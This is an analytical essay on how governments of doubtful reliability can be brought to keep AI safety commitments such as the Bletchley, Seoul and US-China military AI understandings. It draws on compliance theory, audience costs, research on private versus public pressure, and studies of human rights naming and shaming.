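# Getting governments of doubtful reliability to keep AI safety commitments: private negotiation, public challenge and moral authority

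## What governments have promised on AI, and why the promises are doubted

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the US and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always take part in military decisions involving artificial intelligence (AI). Neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so neither has an agreed text against which to judge the other's conduct.

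Governments have made AI safety promises since 2023. Some cover the most capable AI models, which are built mostly by private companies, and others cover the use of AI by armed forces. Diplomats have long faced the questions of whether a government will keep such a promise and what others can do when they suspect it will not. Most of the evidence comes from arms control, trade and the environment.

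The first wide agreement on AI safety came out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union resolved to cooperate on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to make national policies to match, though they added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. China joined the declaration but not a narrower statement on testing models, published in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies made at the same summit.

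The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. The ministers went further than anyone had at Bletchley. They named two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous (helping non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight) and planned to work out thresholds of severe risk. But they used noncommittal wording such as "recognize", "plan" and "affirm our shared intent". The nearest thing to a check was the organisers' plan, in the UK Government's summit programme *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), to ask a limited number of participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments.

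| Date | Commitment | Parties | Legal form | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | About 60 states, including the US and China | Political statement | None |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China but not Russia; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Political declaration | None |
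| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU; neither China nor Russia | Political declarations | None beyond voluntary updates |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | About 60 states, including the US but not China | Political statement | None |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | US and China | Matching summaries of a summit meeting | None |
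| September 2026 | Channel for alerts about serious AI incidents | US and China | Summit arrangement | Alerts only, at each side's discretion |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, Shenzhen | US and China | Oral understanding | None |

### Terms

Here a commitment is any statement by which a government binds itself to act or to refrain from acting, whether in a treaty, a joint statement or an oral understanding. A definition that covered only treaties would leave almost nothing to study, because none of the entries in the table is a treaty. Compliance is conduct that matches the commitment, whatever the reason for it, so a government that never wanted to let software launch nuclear weapons complies with the November 2024 statement without effort. Compliance does not guarantee success. The members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population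 still crashed because the quotas were too high.

A government is of doubtful reliability when its incentives, record, capacity or wording give others reason to doubt that it will keep a commitment. This is not a judgement about its political system.

Quiet negotiation means raising a complaint or a demand without telling the public or third states. For example, Chinese officials could privately ask their American counterparts whether a new US weapons programme fits the Shenzhen understanding. It would be a public challenge if China's foreign ministry announced that the programme broke the understanding and called on the US government to answer. A government can try quiet negotiation first, with both sides knowing that a public challenge is the next step.

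Leverage means the material benefits or penalties that the challenging side can give or withhold. The US government has some over China because it licenses the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced AI chips that Chinese buyers can lawfully obtain, according to Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Moral authority is the ability to influence others, without reward or force, because they regard the speaker as right or impartial. Great powers tend to have plenty of leverage but, in their rivals' eyes, rather little moral authority.

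### Five sources of doubt

**Gain from cheating.** When several governments accept the same restraint, each would do better still by being the only one to break it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the warships of the main naval powers, and several of them exceeded the limits or misreported their ships. The United States built two aircraft carriers of close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. An Italian cruiser and a Japanese one were each 20 percent larger than announced, and Japan's breaches were the most systematic. On AI, Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins" (his administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI), according to *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times (Frudd, 2026). Two months earlier, his Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington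 think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Russia's government is party to none of the commitments in the table, which gives the United States and China a reason to hedge.

Outsiders cannot see some of the conduct that the AI statements cover. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international agency carries out routine and special inspections, as the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes. The AI statements have no similar system. Only people inside an American, Chinese or Russian command post can see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. Governments also hide things that outsiders could otherwise observe. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although it had promised the Soviet Union not to deliberately conceal anything in ways that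 impeded verification.

The promises are doubted partly because their wording is vague. Bessent's account of Shenzhen contains two different thresholds, "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and a commander could make many decisions that fall under the first but not the second. Xi was more general still, telling Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. The statement of November 2024 is partly more precise. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) both specify human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House text adds that both leaders stressed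 developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but this wording does not rule out any specific conduct.

Both Cold War powers exploited loose wording in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. The Reagan administration put forward a "broad interpretation" that would have allowed it to develop and test a space-based defence. When Congress insisted on the traditional reading, Pentagon lawyers approved each test under classified rules that no Soviet lawyer had seen. More detail does not fully solve the problem, because a long list of prohibitions lets a government argue that anything not listed is allowed.

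**Lack of domestic capacity.** Any government can refrain from testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, but to cut pollution it must control power stations and drivers. AI commitments divide in the same way. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear launch depends on a state's own forces, while the safety of frontier models depends on companies. All three powers have had trouble with the second kind of commitment. Inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear programme had used suppliers in the United States, where the will and the means to control exports were presumably strong. When the Soviet Union broke up, it was doubtful whether its successor states had the skills and money to destroy the weapons it had promised to destroy. When Biden met Xi in November 2024, he welcomed China's controls on 55 synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals and its closure of online platforms and companies, which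 gives some idea of how much policing such a promise takes.

A promise may not survive a change of government or policy. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A government weighing an American president's promise now has to consider that the next president may abandon it. Biden made the nuclear statement with Xi about two months before he left office. Policy can also change under the same leader. China broke off several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and restored them more than a year later. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty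 limiting Russian and American nuclear arsenals.

### Management or enforcement

How seriously to take these doubts depends partly on why governments break promises in general, and scholars disagree about that. In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) attribute most breaches to causes other than bad faith. They begin by admitting that nobody can measure how often states comply. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to score that record. The claims that states usually keep their agreements and that they keep them only when it suits them are therefore both assumptions. Chayes and Chayes choose the first because it is more useful to someone trying to improve compliance.

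Governments plausibly tend to keep their agreements. Officials cannot reconsider the pros and cons of an agreement every day, so bureaucracies follow the existing rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the others. Governments also shape agreements to suit their own interests during negotiations. The care they take over drafting suggests that they feel some obligation to obey the law.

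When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes look first to ambiguous language, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Punishing these countries would have achieved nothing. Chayes and Chayes also do not ask for perfect compliance, only for an overall level that still protects what the rule is for. Drivers on American highways, for example, average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and the police tolerate it. Chayes and Chayes accept that some breaches are deliberate, and their main example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

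Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their agreements but argue that little follows from this, because governments mostly choose agreements they can easily keep. They compare this with a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They call an agreement "deep" to the extent that it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow agreements need little enforcement, so a good record of keeping them is no evidence that states will keep deep ones.

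Their model makes the point with tariffs. Two states would each charge 100 percent without a treaty, and a treaty lowers both rates. A state that cheats gains for one period, after which the other retaliates by returning to high tariffs for *n* periods. Write *G* for the one-time gain from cheating, *B* for what each side gets from mutual compliance in each period, and δ for the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. The treaty holds if

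*G* ≤ *B*(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

As the treaty gets deeper, *G* rises faster than *B*, so *n* must rise too. In their example, a tariff cut of 5 percent takes two periods of retaliation to sustain. With δ at 0.95, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The figures are illustrative, and the reasoning applies only where a party can gain by cheating. If the parties only need to coordinate, as with a common technical standard, nobody has a reason to cheat.

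The historical evidence supports the enforcement view less clearly than the algebra does. Trade fits the view well, since governments that agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s also made retaliation against violators close to automatic. Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the detentions, but an inspector can also see a tank in harbour far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and the case does not separate the effect of detention from that of easier inspection.

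Downs and colleagues also concede that the treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals look deep and had no enforcement provisions, though the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say how deep they really were. They grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Judging a treaty's depth also requires an estimate of what states would have done without it. Chayes and Chayes present the ozone treaty as a modest start that grew steadily more demanding, whereas Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that polluters were ready to make the first cuts anyway. The point about selection still holds, because it requires only that governments prefer promises that are easy to keep.

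By that measure, most of the AI commitments so far are shallow. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the nuclear statement the first of its kind between the two countries, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). But it may have required little of them, since neither is known to have planned to let software make the launch decision. Taken literally, Bessent's words mean that the Shenzhen understanding covers conventional operations, where acting faster than the enemy is an advantage. Years of keeping the nuclear promise would be little evidence that the two countries would keep this one.

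A Chinese diplomat who suspected that the new American command was about to start major operations without a human decision would get different advice from the two schools. On the management view, she should first ask, without accusation, what American officers count as human involvement, and try to agree on a definition. She could do this in the new dialogue on AI, where both sides expect to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). She should also tolerate small departures from the promise if its core holds. The management view does not call for secrecy at all costs, since Chayes and Chayes think that argument between governments often clarifies a rule and that a wider public is often listening.

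On the enforcement view, she should first work out what the United States gains from the breach and what China could withhold in response. To deter a breach, the penalty must hurt the violator at least as much as the breach benefits it, whether or not the penalty is fair or proportionate to the harm China suffered. Both schools would advise her to find out more about what the Americans are doing, but Downs and colleagues think discovery is useful mainly because of the reaction that follows.

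Penalties and patience can both be mistakes. Penalties will not give a government a capacity it lacks, and they may start a round of retaliation over a misunderstanding. Patience may encourage a government to go further. The United States did not react when the Soviet Union built its early radars 400 kilometres inside the border, and some observers thought this silence contributed to the decision to build the next one, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside.

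## How private and public pressure can change a government's choice

A Chinese diplomat who suspects that the new American command is about to break the Shenzhen understanding also has to decide whether to complain privately or publicly. If she complains privately, American officials can change course without anyone else noticing. If her ministry announces the complaint, other governments may add to the pressure, but they will also see it if the Americans give way. Political scientists have studied this choice mostly in crises where one state threatens another with force, so their results should be applied with some care when the threat is only to criticise or impose sanctions.

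### How publicity strengthens a threat

A private threat is easy to make and easy to drop, so the target has reason to doubt it. When a leader makes a threat in public, other people can hold it against that leader if he or she backs down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, treats a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that lasts until one side gives up. At any moment, each leader can attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down pays an audience cost, which is the political damage, at home or abroad, from retreating from a public position. This damage grows as the public confrontation goes on.

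A leader who cares little about the dispute will want to quit early, while backing down would do him little political damage, so one who keeps escalating in public shows the other side that he is serious. A leader can also commit himself by going public, because doing so may give him a reason to fight that he did not have at the start. In Fearon's model, the known balance of military power has no direct effect on which side backs down once the crisis has begun, since both sides allowed for it when they entered. The side whose audience would punish a retreat more is less likely to back down, and Fearon expects this to favour democracies.

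Publicity can commit the target government to a position in the same way. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy was about to demand on television that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, worried that the Soviet foreign minister would announce the missiles first and so commit his government to keeping them. If both sides commit themselves before either knows how determined the other is, they may fight over something neither would otherwise have thought worth a war.

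Publicity also brings in third states. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) starts from the standard view that exposing a breach supports the rule. On this view, governments that know of the breach can punish it together, the violator's reputation suffers, and governments that keep the rule can trust that they will learn of others' cheating. Exposure may also trigger domestic law. US laws dating from 1976 prescribe sanctions for nuclear proliferation, so an American government that publicly acknowledged an ally's weapons programme could be obliged to act against the ally.

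### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. They chose cases that should suit the theory, with clear ultimatums or a domestic argument about national credibility. They found no clear example of what would have been the most telling case, in which the public opposed force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished him for not following through.

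Part of their explanation is that leaders avoid threats that would commit them to act. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that created a commitment the government did not already have. Leaders prefer to warn of "grave consequences" without saying when or how they would act. If they later want to retreat, they can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they meant, or that some minor response already fulfilled the threat. They can also point to new information, as the Reagan administration did when it dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

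Voters also seem to care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether the leader kept his word. The political scientist Wolf, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that Americans largely approved when Barack Obama did not enforce his "red line" over Syria's chemical weapons. Wolf thinks audience costs helped bring down Ehud Olmert's Israeli government after the 2006 Lebanon war, so the effect may be real but uncommon. When the public does punish weakness, it often wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. In 1898 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his stern correspondence with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, and observers thought he could no longer back down. But the British public and much of his cabinet were already furious, and Salisbury himself was inclined to be more flexible.

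Finally, the target government has to understand how the pressure works, and authoritarian leaders have often failed to. Before sending missiles to Cuba, Nikita Khrushchev consulted no specialists on the United States and ignored his foreign minister's warning that the missiles would cause a political explosion there. According to some historians, Mao Zedong took criticism in the Indian press in 1959 as proof that India's government supported the rebels in Tibet.

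Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who would be severely punished for bluffing do not bluff, so the punishment is never seen. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so the consequences can be observed. Survey experiments have found that people disapprove of an imaginary president who makes an empty threat, but a survey makes the inconsistency obvious in a way that news coverage may not.

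Snyder and Borghard study only threats of force, not promises. Still, if even a military ultimatum seldom binds the leader who issues it, a public complaint about AI probably binds the leader who makes it less, unless voters at home already want a confrontation. The complaint's effects on third states and on the violator's reputation do not depend on whether this argument is right.

### Why a government may yield in private

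Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba after a public threat and a partly secret bargain. Kennedy demanded the withdrawal on television and promised openly not to invade Cuba. He also promised privately to remove obsolete American missiles from Turkey. He was willing to give those up, but he did not want allies to know, because they might conclude that the United States would bargain away their protection too.

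A government suffers an extra harm, called a face cost, when it is seen to yield to outside pressure. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) includes this harm in a model of crisis bargaining in which both the challenger and the target have domestic audiences. Making a threat publicly makes the target more likely to believe it, but also makes yielding more humiliating. A private threat is less credible but easier to give in to, and Kurizaki finds that it can be just as effective at making the target yield as a fully credible public one. He illustrates this with the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada.

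A private threat still needs some credibility. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, lists several mechanisms that could make one credible without an audience. One, which he takes from the political scientist Anne Sartori, is that governments need to keep a reputation in bargaining. If a diplomat bluffs today, other governments may not believe a sincere threat from her next year.

Some evidence suggests that officials take private messages seriously. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, comparing Soviet statements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Private statements influenced those assessments more than public ones, which were noisier, and actions influenced them more than either. The evidence comes from one government's records of one long crisis,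 and it concerns whether the White House believed a threat, not whether it gave in.

Publicity can make a government withdraw a concession it made in private. In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed with the United States to cancel an order for German reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium for bombs, in return for arms and security guarantees. After someone leaked the deal to the American press, Brazil called it off and never made another like it. Later American pressure angered both Brazil and Argentina so much that they put aside a quarrel over hydroelectric resources and began to cooperate on nuclear technology.

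Humiliation was probably only part of the reason. American intelligence also thought Brazil's leaders simply wanted the technology and were confident enough to resist anyone who tried to stop them. Brazil dismantled the programme in 1990, after years of talks with Argentina had reassured both countries. Carnegie and Carson do not credit American pressure for this.

A government that publicly challenges another can also lose the channels it uses to complain. China cut military channels in 2022 in response to a visit to Taiwan, not a complaint about a broken promise, but a public accusation could provoke the same response. The two governments would then have fewer ways to clear up a misunderstanding about what an AI system had done.

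### When exposing a breach leads to more breaches

Besides hardening the violator, publicity may make other governments less willing to comply. Carnegie and Carson describe two ways this can happen. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that others are breaking the rule and concludes that doing the same would bring it less disgrace than it had thought. Similarly, researchers have found that taxpayers become more willing to cheat when they learn how many others do. In the threat mechanism, a government learns that a rival has gained a dangerous capability and breaks the rule to defend itself.

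Their model has three countries. One may violate a rule, another (the enforcer) detects violations and can punish them, and the third is deciding whether to keep complying. The enforcer does best to publicise a violation if exposure and punishment will make the violator stop, because the third country then sees the rule upheld. It should also publicise a violation it cannot stop if the third country is unlikely to copy it. It should hide a violation only when the violator will not stop and the third country would copy it.

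Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes, using declassified American documents. The United States shared what it knew about eight of them and concealed what it knew about the other five (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990). American officials had thought all five of the concealed programmes were hard to reverse and likely to spread.

By 1969 the US government had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that no pressure would make it disarm. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that more distant countries would lose interest in the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapon secret.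 The *New York Times* reported on the weapon in 1970, but the US government still hoped that without official confirmation other states would be unsure enough to hold back.

The 13 cases fit the theory well, though Carnegie and Carson admit that other motives could also explain American silence about Pakistan. The documents are evidence of what American officials feared, but it is harder to know whether Egypt or West Germany would have built a bomb after an American announcement.

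Concealment can also do harm in the long term. If other states know that the enforcer sometimes hides breaches, its silence no longer reassures them, and some may arm against a programme that does not exist. Promising to reveal everything would not solve this, because the enforcer will be tempted to break the promise whenever it finds a breach it cannot reverse. After the Gulf War of 1991, governments discovered how far Iraq had advanced in a programme that the United States had kept quiet about. International inspectors gained wider powers over the following years, and Carnegie and Carson think that distrust of American discretion may have been part of the reason.

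South Korea's case falls between secrecy and a public challenge. In 1975 the United States worked out that South Korea was seeking a nuclear weapon. It threatened in private to cut $225 million a year in military aid and made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also consulted the countries that might supply the technology and arranged for officials to leak the story to the American press, but it did not officially accuse its ally. South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and the whole weapons programme that December. Carnegie and Carson count this as publicity because their definition includes telling other governments. But South Korea's leaders could give way without answering a formal accusation. They also depended on the United States for their defence, and the record does not show how much the leaks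 added to that pressure.

AI commitments may be especially vulnerable to these two mechanisms, since new norms tend to be the most fragile. If China announced that American forces had stopped involving humans in major operations, Russia's government would have an excuse, and perhaps a military reason, to do the same.

### A worked example

A small model illustrates why negotiating quietly first, with a public challenge held in reserve, could succeed where private or public pressure alone fails. The model was made for this text with invented numbers, so it is not evidence about any real government.

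Suppose a government gains *v* = 10 from breaking a promise, and the challenger can impose a material penalty of *s* = 30. The chance that it does so is *q* = 0.3 if the matter stays private. This rises to *q′* = 0.5 if the matter becomes public, because publicity brings in third states and makes it harder for the challenger to let the matter drop. The government loses *r* = 1 in reputation if it defies a public challenge and *f* = 7 in face if it yields to one. It loses nothing by complying in private.

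| Approach | Payoff from violating | Payoff from complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pressure only | 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1 | 0 | Violate |
| Public challenge from the start | 10 − 0.5 × 30 − 1 = −6 | −7 | Defy |
| Private request, then public challenge | −6, once the matter is public | 0, if it complies in private | Comply in private |

Private pressure fails because the expected penalty of 9 is slightly less than the gain from defiance. A public challenge raises the penalty to 16, which would be enough if the government could yield without loss, but yielding in public leaves it even worse off than defying. In the sequenced approach, the government can either retreat quietly and lose nothing or face a public dispute in which it will lose at least 6 whatever it does, so it retreats.

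The result depends on the numbers. With the penalty and probabilities above, the sequenced approach deters any violation worth less than 16, while private pressure alone deters only those worth less than 9. If the face cost were 5, the government would also yield to an immediate public challenge, and the private stage would only spare it some embarrassment. The model also reproduces what happened to Brazil's secret deal. If a quiet concession leaks, the government must choose again between losing 7 by yielding and losing 6 by defying, so it cancels the concession.

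In this model, moral authority works poorly without leverage. With *s* = 0, the government gains 10 by violating in private and still gains 9 by defying a public challenge, so criticism alone would deter it only if the loss of reputation exceeded the gain. Moral authority can still reduce the leverage that a challenger needs. With *r* = 1, the sequenced approach requires a penalty above 18, but if a more respected critic could raise *r* to 4, a penalty above 12 would be enough. The model leaves out the possibility that moral authority might persuade a government that it wants *v* less than it thought.

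### What the example takes for granted

The most doubtful assumption is that the challenger will go public. By the time the challenger has to decide, the government has already refused in private and would defy a public challenge too. Going public would damage relations, might reveal how the challenger gathers intelligence, and would not bring compliance. If the challenger thinks only about this dispute, it will stay silent, and a government that foresees this will ignore the private request.

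A challenger might go ahead anyway because it expects other disputes and wants governments to believe it next time, or because its own law requires it or its voters demand it. The threat can work without being certain. If *p* is the chance that the challenger follows through, refusing in private is worth 1 − 7*p*, so any chance above about 14 percent is enough to deter refusal. The threshold is this low only because private pressure nearly succeeds by itself in this example. If a private dispute carried no risk of a penalty, the chance would have to exceed 62.5 percent.

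Carnegie and Carson's findings suggest when a government might reasonably doubt a threat to reveal its breach. The United States tended to keep quiet when the violator would not give way and other states were likely to copy it. A violator in that position can expect the challenger to want secrecy as much as it does. It may even gain bargaining power by threatening to reveal its own breach.

The example also assumes that the challenger knows about the breach. Suppose instead that the government, after a private warning, decides whether to continue in secret, and that the challenger detects a continued breach with probability *d* and then goes straight to a public challenge. Continuing is worth 10 to the government if undetected and −6 if detected, or 10 − 16*d* on average. The government therefore complies only if *d* is above 0.625, and such a high chance of detection would be hard to achieve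 for conduct inside a command post.

Even if a challenger always follows through on its warnings, they do not deter the first breach. A government that expects a private warning before any penalty can violate until it is warned and then stop, having lost nothing. If the challenger gives a fresh warning each time, the government will not comply from the start unless detection is certain. Carnegie and Carson's model has a similar gap, which they close by assuming that a government complies from the start when it would do equally well by violating and then stopping. A challenger could instead penalise the first breach, for example with an inspection or the loss of a licence, and keep that penalty private too.

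Lastly, the government's leaders must be able to control the conduct in question, which is harder with private companies than with their own armed forces. Suppose the leaders would lose 7 by stopping the conduct, counting both money and political trouble, but only 6 in a public dispute. They would refuse the private request, and they would have even less reason to yield in public, where they would also lose face. Technical help that reduced the loss from stopping the conduct to below 6 would secure compliance without a larger penalty.

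## What studies of many cases have found

Models can show how pressure on a government might work, but not how often it does. Most of the evidence on that comes from human rights. Campaigners and governments have publicly criticised states over torture, elections and political prisoners for decades, so researchers have thousands of cases of this "naming and shaming" to compare. They know much less about quiet negotiation because, as the political scientists Myrick and Weinstein note in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, outsiders cannot observe it.

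### Countries after public criticism

In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton presents what she calls the first global statistical analysis of what governments do after such criticism. It covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted criticism from three sources: Amnesty International's reports and press releases, human rights articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at each government's conduct the following year, using a 0 to 8 scale for political terror (including killing, torture and disappearances) and a 0 to 6 scale for violations of political rights (such as rigged elections). She controlled for earlier abuses, wealth, population, war and type of government.

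Terror did not fall after criticism, and it rose slightly after criticism by Amnesty, though her estimate implies a difference of only about a tenth of a point between the least and the most criticised countries. Torture and disappearances also became somewhat more common in countries that several sources had criticised. Violations of political rights tended to fall. The fall was too small to distinguish from chance in her main results, but it was clearer three years after the criticism.

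Hafner-Burton offers two explanations: some governments give critics an easy, visible reform and use violence to cancel its effect, while others want reform but cannot stop the violence. Nigeria has had both. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, held local elections partly in response to foreign pressure, while his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from voting. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, wanted reform, and he changed laws and dismissed officials. But he could not stop ethnic and local fighting, which killed almost 1,000 people within a few months. The statistics cannot show whether a government was unwilling or unable to stop the violence.

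She also found that criticism did not work better on democracies or on governments that had ratified human rights treaties. After criticism, governments that had ratified treaties often did worse on political rights than governments that had not. A signed commitment gives critics something to quote, but on this evidence it does not make the government more responsive to them.

Other researchers are more optimistic. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, criticism by human rights organisations can have a powerful effect on basic rights such as freedom from torture when local organisations are also active, or when other governments and international bodies join in. The effect is stronger when both happen. The results of criticism from a single foreign organisation may therefore be a poor guide to what a coordinated public challenge could achieve.

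### Easy cases and hard cases

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what the criticised governments would have done if they had not been criticised. Hafner-Burton accepts that governments that used more terror after the criticism might have used even more without it. The difficulty gets worse if critics try quiet negotiation first, because the public cases are then the ones that talks could not settle.

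Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments break a promise. In 60 cases, the government gains little from the breach and stops after a private complaint. In the other 40, a private complaint fails, so the challenger goes public, and 10 of the governments then stop. Only 4 of those 40 would have stopped if the challenger had kept the matter private.

| | Cases | Breaches that end | Share |
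|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases, private complaint | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Hard cases, public challenge | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| The same hard cases if kept private | 40 | 4 | 10% |

In this example, publicity raised the success rate in the hard cases from 10 to 25 percent. A researcher cannot see this, because nobody observes what would have happened with the same 40 governments in private. The researcher would see only that the private cases succeeded 100 percent of the time and the public ones 25 percent, and might conclude that publicity does harm.

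The error is even larger if some of the 60 governments gave way because they expected a public challenge next. In those cases, the threat of publicity contributed to the result even though no publicity occurred. If a sequenced approach worked perfectly, the private talks would succeed and no public challenges would take place, so a study of public criticism would miss its effect.

Publicity can also look more effective than it is if campaigners choose cases that they expect to win. Their choice of targets does not closely follow the severity of abuses. In 2000 eleven countries had the worst possible score for terror, but only three of them were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most, a list that also included the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Politics of Naming and Shaming*, an Emory University thesis, draws on nearly 40,000 reports by more than 90 human rights organisations.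 It shows that organisations that deal directly with governments concentrate on the worst offenders but are less likely to criticise them harshly. Those that work indirectly tend to report too much on states with good records and too little on states with bad ones.

Statisticians try to correct for selection by finding something that affects how much criticism a country attracts but is otherwise unrelated to how it treats its people. In her analysis of terror, Hafner-Burton used the size of a country's armed forces and the share of UN votes it missed. The estimated effects were in the same direction as before, but these two factors predicted criticism poorly, and she advises particular caution about the result. Large armed forces might also make terror easier to carry out, in which case the correction would not work.

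### Individual prisoners

Studies of prisoners allow a closer comparison, because some prisoners in a country attract foreign attention and others do not. Outcomes in famous cases have varied. In September 1993 China freed the dissident Wei Jingsheng six months early, nine days before the vote on whether Beijing would host the 2000 Olympic Games. But Liu Xiaobo died in custody in 2017 despite having won the Nobel Peace Prize.

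Gruffydd-Jones (2021), in *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners*, examined the cases of political prisoners in China from 1994 to 2017. For each case he recorded whether international human rights groups, major foreign media or the US State Department had drawn attention to it, and whether the prisoner was released early, as The World's *Protest projections* (2022) describes. Before sentencing, publicity made release over 70 percent more likely. The figure is relative, so if 10 in 100 detainees would otherwise have gone free, publicity would raise the number to about 17. After sentencing, publicity had no effect, and in recent years it may have reduced the chance of early release. High-level meetings with the United States were also associated with more releases from detention before trial, but there was no sign of more releases after sentencing.

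Part of the reason may be that local security forces make many arrests on their own initiative. The central government may care little about a particular detainee at first, and releasing someone before trial does not reverse a court's decision. Selection also affects the results, so they do not establish that complaining early works better. If the authorities free the detainees they care least about before trial, those who reach sentencing are the ones they most want to keep. Later publicity might fail because these cases are harder, not because it came too late.

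The study by Myrick and Weinstein is more useful for judging a combination of public and private pressure. They examined a US government campaign to free twenty women held as political prisoners in several countries. They compared the women's release rate with the rates for women on a longer list that the State Department had considered for the campaign and for other women imprisoned in the same countries at the same time. Both comparisons suggest that the campaign was highly effective. The main doubt is how officials chose the twenty. If they preferred women whose release already looked achievable, the comparisons overstate the campaign's effect. The group is also small, so a single release changes its success rate by five percentage points.

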